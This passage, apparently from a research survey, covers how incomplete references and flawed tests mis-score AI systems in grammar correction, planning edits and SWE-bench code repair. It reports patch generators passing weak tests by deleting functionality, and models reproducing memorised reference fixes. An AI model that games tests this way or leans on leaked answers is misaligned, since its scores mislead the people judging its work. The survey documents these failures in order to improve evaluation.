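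A related error can arise even without reference answers. One common way to estimate a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of a question asking for a headache drug that needs no prescription. Of twenty answers, six are acetaminophen and twelve are ibuprofen. All eighteen are right, but the estimated confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3.

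Wang and colleagues tested this on 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B increased from 48.0 to 61.7 per cent, while its confidence by this method fell from 51.3 to 35.9 per cent. The much smaller 8B version's confidence fell by only about 6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model can produce more of the right answers and so alternates among them. A short list could put such a model at a disadvantage, because it may give correct answers that the list omits.

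### What the remedies cost

Collecting more references can capture more acceptable answers, but it is slow. Bryant and Ng's ten annotators each spent about 45 minutes per essay, or roughly 375 hours in total for 50 essays, and adding a ninth reference hardly changed the scores. The added references also tend to repeat common answers, so the list continues to favour systems that give those answers.

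Language models can write references more cheaply. In *JELV*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four models propose corrections for 38,692 sentences that had one reference each. An automatic filter then reduced the average in the main part of the collection from 11.5 corrections per sentence to 3.9. They trained correction systems on the remaining corrections, which improved the systems slightly. If used as a test, these corrections would favour systems that write like the four models.

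A list of acceptable answers can be complete if the questions are narrow enough. Wang and colleagues asked about things such as prime numbers and the winners of a given award between two dates, and excluded questions like "Tell me a great scientist in 2025". Even so, their automatic filters removed 92.4 per cent of their data, and ten experts checked the rest by hand. The remaining questions each have a settled set of answers, so they are of little help in studying what is sensible.

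Rules can accept answers that nobody thought of. Caglar and colleagues' rule about neighbouring cities covers every such bus and taxi without listing them. Applying a rule takes almost no effort, but any mistaken assumption in it affects every answer. Even a loose rule can reject good answers. Choshen and Abend tried accepting any correction that changed the same words as a reference, whatever it changed them to. This would accept many bad corrections, but even with ten references the perfect system passed only 54 per cent of the time.

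The remaining option is to judge the answers the list rejects. In *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, Rozovskaya and Roth (2021) used references made by correcting the system's own output, so valid corrections stay unchanged. Where the usual reference reads "gave a great performance", a system that writes "had great performance" no longer loses marks for choosing a different verb. Scores rose by 20 to 40 points. Some of the rise may come from leniency, because a person correcting a system's sentence may accept wording they would never have chosen.

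This work has to be repeated for every new system, which is expensive if people do all of it. In the study of GPT-4o's 1,730 corrections, two language models judged each case first, and people decided only where the two disagreed. This cut the human work by 64 per cent. But people don't always agree either. When Ryu and colleagues asked four people which of two corrections was better, at least three of the four chose the same one in only 50 of 100 cases.

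Zhan and colleagues automated the whole step with a program that judges each unlisted edit by whether it is grammatical, keeps the meaning and makes the sentence more fluent. The language models that supplied its training labels were instructed to treat a plain swap of synonyms as invalid unless it improves the sentence, so some harmless edits still count as errors. The slower version, a chain of three language models, agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time. The faster one agreed 79 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent of the edits it accepted were valid. These figures imply that the faster version accepts about 72 per cent of valid edits and 14 per cent of invalid ones.

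If this faster judge checked everything the list rejected for Systems A and B, their scores would rise from .32 and .42 to about .69 and .61. The order would be right, but A's lead would be .08 instead of .20. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both systems, but a judge can easily favour one style. When Ryu and colleagues added fluent rewrites to their own judge's training data, its agreement with people rose by about 2 points on comparisons between a rewriting system and a traditional one, but fell by 2 to 4 points on comparisons between two traditional systems.

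Zhan and colleagues built a new score around their judge, and its correlation with human rankings stayed at about .97 when they added fluent corrections. The score combines edits with a separate measure of fluency, and the best weight on fluency for this comparison was 1.00. That left no weight for the edits, so the correlation isn't evidence for the judge. Their comparisons of individual sentences are better evidence, because agreement with people in those comparisons fell when they removed the judge.

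If the list accepts no invalid answers, an evaluator who only wants to compare systems can check just a random sample of the rejected answers from each one. The list rejects 68 per cent of System A's answers, and about 71 per cent of those are valid, so A's corrected score is .32 + .68 × .71, or .80. Checking 100 rejected answers from each system would give a margin of error of about .06 for A and .05 for B, which is small enough to show that A is better.

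### What carries over to planning edits

Grammar correction has no exact test of validity, so a more permissive list or judge always risks accepting bad sentences. In planning, a checker can reject every unsound edit, so false acceptances can come only from edits that are sound but unreasonable. If *w* is the share of outputs that are sound but unreasonable, the score becomes *vc* + *wf*, where *v* is now the share that are both sound and reasonable, and *f* applies only to the unreasonable edits that pass the checker.

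The checker also reduces the work of judging, because only edits that are sound but did not count as reasonable need a second look. In Caglar and colleagues' unsolvability test, GPT-4 working alone produced 263 such edits. If a quarter of them turned out to be sensible, the number of reasonable edits would rise from 136 to about 202.

A program can also list every small planning edit. In the traveller's task, adding any one of 27 facts makes the trip possible. A few people could judge all 27 in an afternoon, so nobody would have to estimate how many acceptable answers the list left out. This stops working for larger edits, because 579 candidate facts form more than 167,000 possible pairs.

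A system no longer gains by doing nothing, because an unsolvable problem stays unsolvable if left unchanged. A milder incentive remains, because a system can still score well by proposing the kind of fact that experimenters usually delete. If the reference is a bus service, a system that always proposes buses has higher coverage than one that sometimes proposes an equally good taxi.

The evidence from grammar applies directly to deciding which sound edits are sensible. Competent people will probably propose different edits, and one person's list will miss many of them. None of the planning studies described so far asked several people to repair the same problem independently. Bryant and Ng's design would work well here. Researchers could collect ten people's edits, discard the unsound ones, and count how many of the rest are in the acceptable set. If a large share is missing from the set,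 a language model's low score against it may be weak evidence of how well the model edits.

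## Audits of code changes that pass or fail their tests

Researchers who study automatic code repair have more edits that satisfy a checker than planning researchers do. In several studies, they reviewed the checker's verdicts for errors. Most of the recent studies concern SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark in which a language model has to fix real problems in published software.

### How SWE-bench grades a change

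SWE-bench takes its 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects hosted on GitHub. For each task, someone had reported a problem (an *issue*), and a developer had fixed it with a *pull request*, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging. The language model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the developer's change, which serves as the reference, or the tests that came with it.

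OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes grading each change with two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and passed after the developer's fix, so passing them is a sign that the problem is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so passing them is a sign that the change hasn't broken anything else. A change that fails any test in either group gets no credit.

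In one SWE-bench task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the new test checks that it returns that expression. Any proper fix will pass, regardless of where or how it changes the code. SWE-bench is therefore more permissive than a score that compares an answer with a reference text. But a developer wrote the tests to check one particular solution, so they may fail a different solution that is correct or pass one that is incorrect.

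### Patches that delete the problem

Weak tests misled researchers before language models could write useful patches. GenProg, a program that searched for patches by making random changes to code, was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined the 414 patches behind that figure and found that only 110 passed the tests. The rest had been accepted because of faults in the grading scripts, many of which checked that a program had finished without reporting an error but not that its output was right.

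Of the 110 patches that passed their tests, five were correct, and these fixed two of the 105 bugs. In effect, 104 of the 110 only removed functionality. Often the bug was in a feature that only one test used, so removing the feature made the test pass. One set of patches removed a faulty overflow check from an image library and so reopened a security hole that let an attacker run code remotely.

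Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a program that can only remove functionality. It deletes statements, makes a function return early, or makes a condition always true or always false. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. Kali is a useful baseline, like random guessing in the travel domain. Its patches resemble the repair that deletes the condition that doors must be unlocked.

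Stricter tests eliminated GenProg's wrong patches but did not help it find correct ones for the same bugs. Qi and colleagues corrected the grading scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced none.

The paper also explains that the projects' own developers had managed with such weak tests because they understood the programs and wanted to fix them, so a few tests were enough to catch slips. GenProg's search used only the tests, so the same suite can be adequate for people's changes but useless for a machine's.

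### Patches that pass but behave differently

Qi and colleagues could be confident in their verdicts because the correct behaviour was clear for every bug, which is often not the case in SWE-bench. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 passing patches from three systems. The patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after having software developers remove unfair ones.

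SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break a distant part of the project unnoticed. Wang and colleagues first ran all of the developers' test files, and 7.8 per cent of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed, not counting failures that concerned only coding style. One patch changed how the web framework Django encoded session data, and the existing decoding function could no longer read the result.

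They then looked for differences between each patch and the reference that no developer had tested. Their program, PatchDiff, finds functions that depend on the changed code and prompts a language model to write tests that pass with one version and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards those with inconsistent results. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 per cent).

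A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of the 260 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to determine | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in how SymPy creates points in a plane. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but with automatic evaluation switched off it also rejected ordinary points. The developer corrected the check. The system's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted ordinary points again but also accepted ones with imaginary coordinates. The patch had the old problem of deleting functionality, though only in that setting.

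One of the undecidable cases is a patch for Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Users couldn't save certain figures to a file because each figure was attached to a canvas, the object that displays it, and the canvas couldn't be saved. The patch drops the canvas on saving and leaves it empty when the figure is loaded again, which is common practice. The developer's version keeps the canvas accessible after loading. The user who reported the issue asked only for saving to work. Both versions do that, and nothing in the project's records settles whether the canvas should still be there after loading.

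Wang and colleagues estimate from the clear errors alone that 11.0 per cent of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the systems' scores by a little over 6 percentage points. If every undecidable patch were wrong too, the share would be about 31 per cent. The range is wide mostly because there is no criterion for judging the undecidable patches. Inspecting more patches would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't determine what users want from a reloaded figure.

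In 21 of the 77 cases, the patch differed from the reference because it added something, and in only four because it left something out. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 clear errors. Needless changes are less acceptable here than in the traveller's task, where an extra bus does no harm.

False acceptances can also distort comparisons between systems. LearnByInteract solved 60.2 per cent of the tasks and OpenHands 53.0 per cent, but more of LearnByInteract's patches differed from the reference. Without the patches that differed, its lead shrinks from 7.2 points to 2.2.

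Patches from a much stronger language model diverge from the reference at about the same rate. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0 per cent of the Verified tasks. A language model then wrote new tests to distinguish each passing patch from the reference, and the share of tasks with a passing patch fell to 58.2 per cent. The loss is 26.8 percentage points, or nearly 32 per cent of the passing patches, though the paper gives it as 26.8 per cent of them.

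Ma and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call these patches flawed. Their comparison counts any behaviour that passes under the reference and fails under the patch, and Wang and colleagues could not determine the importance of two thirds of the differences they inspected. When Ma and colleagues also gave the model a structured English specification based on the reference, it passed the tests on 97.8 per cent of the tasks, and the share of passing patches that differed fell to about 18 per cent. Some of the earlier differences therefore probably arose because the issue didn't specify what the developer wanted.

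A formal specification could in principle settle such questions, because a proof covers every input the specification allows. Ma and colleagues wrote specifications and machine-checked proofs for all 500 tasks, using the known fixes as a guide. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications from the issue and the code, only 56 per cent passed an audit by language models. Most of the others failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour, so code could satisfy them and still leave the issue unsolved.

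### Correct changes that fail

These audits covered only patches that had passed the tests, so they could not show how many good patches had failed. OpenAI looked into that when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It had 93 developers examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people working separately on each. They flagged 61.1 per cent of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 per cent for unclear descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks because at least one of the three reviewers had found a serious problem.

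One audited task concerns a setting in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that had no effect. The user who filed the issue reports this and asks whether they have missed something. The tests require a warning that the setting is deprecated, with wording that developers agreed on in a discussion the language model can't see, so a change that made the setting work instead would fail.

By early 2026, progress on the filtered benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the language models or the tasks were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks, 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem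 they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| The tests require particular details of implementation. | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention. | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, has a flaw of the first kind in the table. The issue is a request for diagrams that show the types a programmer has declared. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name appears only in the developer's solution, not in the issue. A change that draws the diagrams correctly but gives the function another name fails before the tests run.

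The sympy-18199 task shows how tests can check for features that the task description doesn't mention. The developer's pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The tests check all three, but the description covers only one. Language models often fixed the problem described but failed on the other two.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. Unfair tests cause failures, so they should be far more common among these tasks than among the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Even if every task outside the audit is sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, are flawed. That is more than the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated for the whole benchmark.

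An audit of frequent failures will also mostly miss tests that are too easy to pass, because such tests seldom cause a failure. OpenAI's figures are therefore good evidence of false rejection but provide very little information about false acceptance.

Unfair tests lower some systems' scores more than others, because a language model that has memorized the developer's fix can supply names that the tests require but the task description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of reference fixes or task descriptions, in some cases word for word.

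The scores suggest that strong models now pass some of the flawed tests. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 425 tasks, or 85.0 per cent, but OpenAI's audit leaves only 418 without a known flaw. At least seven of the model's successes must therefore be on flawed tasks, whether through memory, a lucky guess or a careful reading of the surrounding code. The tests accept more solutions from a model that writes code as the original developers did.

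*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) directly measured the effect of hidden names in another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. A program traced each test's dependence on names, file locations and exact messages missing from the task description. In 25 of 98 tasks, at least one test needed a name or location that a reader couldn't have inferred. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6 per cent of runs, compared with 48.4 per cent for similar parts without one.

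Harder tasks could also explain that comparison, so Ding also changed a single hidden name in the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled, although the code behaved as before. Removing the affected tests changed scores within individual projects but left the overall ranking of systems much as it was, so a leaderboard can still be useful even when hidden requirements make some of its scores unfair.

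Ding found the problem in at least a third of tasks on benchmarks whose task descriptions came from release notes or language-model summaries. It was almost absent from benchmarks where someone had written the tasks to fit their tests or screened them for the problem.

### Errors in both directions

After its audit of February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and language models' attempts to pick out 286 tasks that looked faulty. Coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and inspect files, investigated each of these tasks, and a researcher made the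 final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks.

The researcher, with the agents' help, judged 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1 per cent) to be broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation. This estimate covers every public task, unlike the 59.4 per cent from the earlier audit, but it could be low because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

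Some of the broken tasks reject good changes because the tests are too strict, or because the description omits a requirement or points to the wrong behaviour. Others accept incomplete changes because the tests barely cover the requested feature. The engineers gave low coverage as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent review, which covered the same tasks but gave people a different amount of help.

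The same checker can easily reject reasonable edits and accept unreasonable ones. Suppose a developer solves the kitchen task by unlocking the door, then writes a single test, which checks only that the starting facts include `(unlocked door1)`. An edit that adds a second, open door between the rooms fails this test, even though the robot can now reach the kitchen. The test would also pass an edit that unlocks `door1` but declares the kitchen already tidy, which leaves the robot with nothing to do.

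The two kinds of error can also cancel out in a score. Suppose 60 of 100 changes are right, and the tests reject 10 of those but accept 8 of the 40 wrong ones. The score is then 58 per cent, very close to the true 60, although 18 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. Those errors would be a serious problem for anyone who used the verdicts to train a language model or to decide which changes to install.

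The simplest way to catch more bad changes is to add tests based on how the reference behaves, but in the Matplotlib case such a test would reject a reasonable patch because it leaves the canvas empty. *SWE-ABS* (2026) tries to avoid this by writing tests that cover the code a change affects but don't depend on the reference's peculiarities. It then creates wrong patches that pass the existing tests and writes more tests to reject them.

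To measure both errors, an evaluator needs changes already known to be correct or incorrect. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects pools of correct and incorrect patches for each issue, then runs a test suite on both. A suite can be too strict, rejecting correct patches, and also too lax, accepting incorrect ones. The same design would suit planning edits, where a program can generate many sound edits and people can sort them into reasonable and unreasonable ones before any language model is tested.

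In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of such audits, the hidden requirements in its tests, and checks for leaked answers. Ganhotra also proposes that each leaderboard report a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

### What maintainers would merge

Even a perfect test of behaviour misses much of what makes a change acceptable to the people who maintain the code. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a study in which four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes. Five language models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote these changes. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one or ask for revisions, and METR didn't tell them which changes came from people and which from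 AI.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent. Maintainers disagree about style, and standards change over time, so a good change has a fair chance of being rejected. To correct for this, METR divided each acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a language model's changes for 34 per cent of the tasks, its corrected rate is 50 per cent.

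After this correction, merge rates averaged 24.2 points below test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. These figures imply that the language models passed the tests on about 58 per cent of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged changes for about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after correction. On the corrected figures, a little over 40 per cent of the passing changes weren't good enough to merge. METR summarises this share as "roughly half".

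The correction rests on an assumption about mistakes in the other direction. Let *m* be the share of changes that deserve merging, and let *a* be the chance that a maintainer accepts one that doesn't. If all 47 human-written changes deserved merging, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} = 0.68\,m + a\,(1-m)$$

Dividing by 0.68 gives *m* only if *a* is zero, meaning that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept one bad change in ten, an acceptance rate of 34 per cent means that about 41 per cent of the changes deserve merging, not 50. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the corrected rate from 62 down to 42 per cent. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old changes, which would make the baseline too high and the correction too small.

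None of this undermines the main finding, because the gap is larger without the correction than with it. It matters more for METR's weaker claim that merge rates are rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference is barely distinguishable from chance. When METR includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a margin of error much larger than that.

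METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing changes across 27 issues, and found a change that the tests had wrongly rejected for only one issue. This result can be consistent with OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks, because a test that unfairly rejects good changes can also reject bad ones, and maintainers require more than working code. METR also didn't choose the 31 changes at random, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five.

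The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are ordinary false acceptances. The third is closer to the difference between a sound planning edit and a reasonable one. Its share varied between language models. Claude 4 Opus had a merge rate barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. GPT-5 did considerably worse on quality than the Claude models.

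Hiding who wrote the changes was an important part of METR's design. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), code reviewers said they would be less willing to accept a change without asking for an explanation if an AI had written it, even when the work was routine and had passed its automatic checks. The drop in willingness was largest for tidying that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, and it was no smaller among experienced reviewers. METR's maintainers could sometimes have guessed the author from the style, so hiding the source reduces this bias without removing it.

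Records of which changes projects merged would be an easier way to gather expert judgement, but a rejection may have nothing to do with the quality of the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-written changes that maintainers had marked as unwanted. Some changes had broken a project's rules on AI, some maintainers refused AI-written code on principle, and others gave no reason except that the change looked AI-generated. In most cases the maintainers left no comment.

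METR warns against reading its results as a limit on what language models can do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after comments from a maintainer. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the objections to style. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) tested a similar idea by turning comments from real code reviews into explicit constraints, with separate tests for whether a change fixes the problem and whether it respects the constraints. Across four language models, 644 repairs fixed the problem, but 221 of them, about a third, broke constraints the models had been given.

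## Plausibility ratings by people and by language models

Software projects have maintainers, so METR could ask them whether they would merge a change. No one has a comparable role for planning edits that involve a locked kitchen or a missing bus route, so an evaluator who wants to know whether such an edit is sensible has to ask people with no special authority, or use a language model in their place. The answers depend a good deal on how the evaluator asks the question.

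### Preferences among equivalent explanations

Planning researchers have mostly asked people about explanations rather than repairs. Suppose a robot reaches the kitchen by walking through the garden, and its owner can't see why it didn't use the hall. The owner's idea of the task differs from the robot's planning model, and an explanation edits the owner's idea until the robot's plan looks like the best one. Researchers call this *model reconciliation*. The robot might explain that the hall door is locked (a fact about the starting state), that it also has to water the garden (a goal), or that opening the hall door sets off an alarm (an effect of an action).

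Earlier work had assumed that people consider explanations equally important when any of them could be enough to justify the plan. Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* and found that people preferred explanations about the effects of actions. This appears to be the preliminary study that Caglar and colleagues cited when they argued that people don't treat logically equivalent edits alike.

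The report supports that argument, but it is only two pages long, and preferring an explanation isn't the same as thinking it likely. The owner may prefer to hear about the alarm because it helps predict what the robot will do next week, even though locked doors are much more common.

People's preference for small edits also depends on the circumstances. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), participants wrote their own explanations. Most listed every difference between the two planning models when they were free to do so, but gave the smallest sufficient explanation when the experimenters limited communication. They seem to have been brief because of that limit, which is no reason to think that smaller changes are more likely. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that explanations can tie for smallest,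 just as edits can.

### One at a time or side by side

Researchers have collected far more ratings of everyday common sense than of planning edits. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) took 125 questions from each of two popular tests, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. Each question has three or five answer options, one of which is marked correct.

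Five people rated each answer on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated more than one answer to the same question, so raters could not compare answers. In both tests, the answer with the highest average rating was not the official one for 28 of the 125 questions (22.4 per cent).

In one of these questions, somebody called Ash has retaken a failed test and redeemed themselves, and the reader has to say how Ash will feel:

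| Answer | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---:|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" ranks first, although it isn't the official answer. All three answers are sensible, and their order depends on very few ratings. Without its single rating of 2, "relieved" would average 4.75 and almost tie with "proud".

Palta and colleagues also had people choose the best answer after seeing all the options together. The majority choice matched the official answer in more than 87 per cent of cases. It still matched about 70 per cent of the time on the questions where the top-rated answer was not the official one. So some of the 22.4 per cent reflects the method of asking, or chance in averages of five ratings, rather than mistakes in the test. But when the researchers inspected these questions, they found that many did have faults,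 most often that the question required an unstated assumption or that an answer didn't fit its wording. They found few such faults in a comparison sample of the same size.

Asking people to choose between edits shows which one they prefer, but not whether they would accept the others. If ten people have to choose either a bus or a taxi for the traveller who needs to get from city B to city C, they may split five against five, which looks like deep disagreement even if all ten consider both services sensible. Having them rate each edit separately would show that they accept both. However, a rater who sees only one edit can miss a better alternative. An express bus from A to C may look fine until the rater notices that a short link from B would fill the only gap. Separate ratings are still the better basis for writing a set of acceptable edits, because the evaluator needs to know which edits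 are good enough. Comparisons are more useful for ranking the edits that pass.

Language models' plausibility ratings also depend on whether the model scores answers together or one at a time. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) had a language model score the plausibility of wrong answers to a question, on the theory that a question is hard if many wrong answers look equally good. On all four datasets, the scores predicted difficulty best when the model scored the whole list at once. On a dataset of questions that need several steps of reasoning, scores given one at a time barely predicted difficulty. But this method depends on comparing answers, so the result doesn't show that scores from a list are closer to people's judgments.

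### Mistakes, disagreements and luck

Two raters may differ because one of them made a mistake or because the criterion allows more than one defensible answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study the second possibility in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The rater who gave "relieved" a 2 might have made a slip and would raise the rating on a second look, or might firmly believe that somebody who fails and then passes feels pride instead of relief. An average treats both cases alike. Adding raters reduces the effect of slips but doesn't resolve a real disagreement.

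*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, separates two causes of real disagreement. An instruction is *ambiguous* if it leaves out context, and *vague* if it relies on a poorly defined concept. "Is it reasonable to mark the kitchen as tidy?" has both faults. It doesn't specify whether the robot's information might be out of date, which one more sentence could fix. It also doesn't define "reasonable", which is harder to fix.

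Raters' mistakes can also be systematic. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people who graded language models' answers often mixed up criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. A fluent argument for an edit could mislead raters in the same way, so it would be sensible to have them rate the edit before reading any argument for it.

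Two raters can also agree by luck. *Kappa* is a common measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases in which the raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 edits, and their disagreements are evenly split:

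| | Balanced edits | Mostly reasonable edits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both say "reasonable" | 40 | 80 |
| Both say "unreasonable" | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement (*pₒ*) | .80 | .80 |
| Chance agreement (*pₑ*) | .50 | .82 |
| Kappa | .60 | −.11 |

In the last column, each rater says "reasonable" 90 times, so they would agree on .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82 of the edits by chance alone. The raters agree on 80 edits in both columns, but in the last column they never agree that an edit is bad. AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, is .76 for that column. AC1 is useful for predicting how often the raters will agree on a similar batch, but kappa is the better guide if their job is to catch the occasional bad edit.

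For the critic that Rosa and colleagues audited, agreement in 13 of 24 cases gives a kappa of only .08. A related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, handles more than two raters and ordered scales. For the people in the study by Palta and colleagues, alpha was .46 on Social IQa and .64 on CommonsenseQA when they rated each answer separately, and .66 and .71 when they chose the best one. Rating and choosing use different scales, so their figures are only loosely comparable. They do suggest that people find it harder to agree about social situations than about general knowledge, and many planning edits involve both.

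### A language model in place of one rater

In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could replace a human rater of plausibility. Their program writes sets of four sentences for psychology experiments. The sentences in each set describe the same event, differ only in who does it, and are meant to range from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. In one set, the event is catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field.

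Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics rated 120 sentences from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible). The averages are for all the sentences in each grade, not only for the example:

| Intended grade | Who catches the ball | Average rating |
|---|---|---:|
| Clearly plausible | A goalie | 1.21 |
| Somewhat plausible | A referee | 1.89 |
| Somewhat implausible | A hockey player | 2.58 |
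| Clearly implausible | A ballerina | 3.86 |

People put the grades in the intended order, and the difference between each grade and the next was statistically reliable. But the third grade was barely past the scale's midpoint of 2.5, and its ratings varied most.

Next, Baghel and colleagues compared two kinds of agreement. They calculated kappa for all 28 pairs of human raters, then for the language model paired with each of the eight people. If the second average is no more than slightly below the first, the model can take one person's place. These are the results for GPT-5.1, set to reason at length:

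| Judgement | People with each other | GPT-5.1 with people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plausibility, exact grade (kappa) | .529 | .530 |
| Plausibility, with partial credit for near misses (weighted kappa) | .806 | .821 |
| Would a photograph reveal this person's job? (kappa) | .277 | .210 |
| Would these two people look alike? (kappa) | .407 | .113 |
| Would these two people look alike? (AC1) | .747 | .774 |

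Of the six language models, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on plausibility. Passing means that a model is about as good as one more student, which is a modest standard because the students often chose different grades. The average of eight people is likely to be more reliable than any one of them, and the test doesn't compare the model with that average.

People agreed poorly with each other about how somebody in a given job would look, probably because each of them imagined the clothes differently. On whether two people would look alike, GPT-5.1 scores well on one of the two statistics and badly on the other. Most pairs are easy to tell apart, so this resembles the lopsided column in the kappa example. GPT-5.1 agreed with people about most pairs but was poor at picking out the few that people thought would look alike. Baghel and colleagues treat this part of their judge as unvalidated.

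The best language model classified only 57 per cent of the sentences in the third grade correctly, which is the most serious weakness for judging edits. A judge can easily classify a ballerina in goal, and presumably a drink that appears from nowhere. Disputed planning edits, such as an express bus that skips a city or a robot that somebody carries through a door, are more like the harder example of the hockey player.

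### When two labels are defensible

When people disagree about borderline cases, an evaluator testing a judge has to decide which label is right. Evaluators usually ask each person to pick one label, take the majority, and count how often the judge matches it. Guerdan and colleagues found that this method can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge.

Forcing a rater to choose between "reasonable" and "unreasonable" causes a problem when the rater thinks both are defensible. People may then lean one way and language models the other, even if their assessments of the edit are the same. Suppose 40 of 100 edits are clearly reasonable, 30 are clearly unreasonable, and 30 could go either way. Suppose also that people call all 30 open cases unreasonable when they have to pick.

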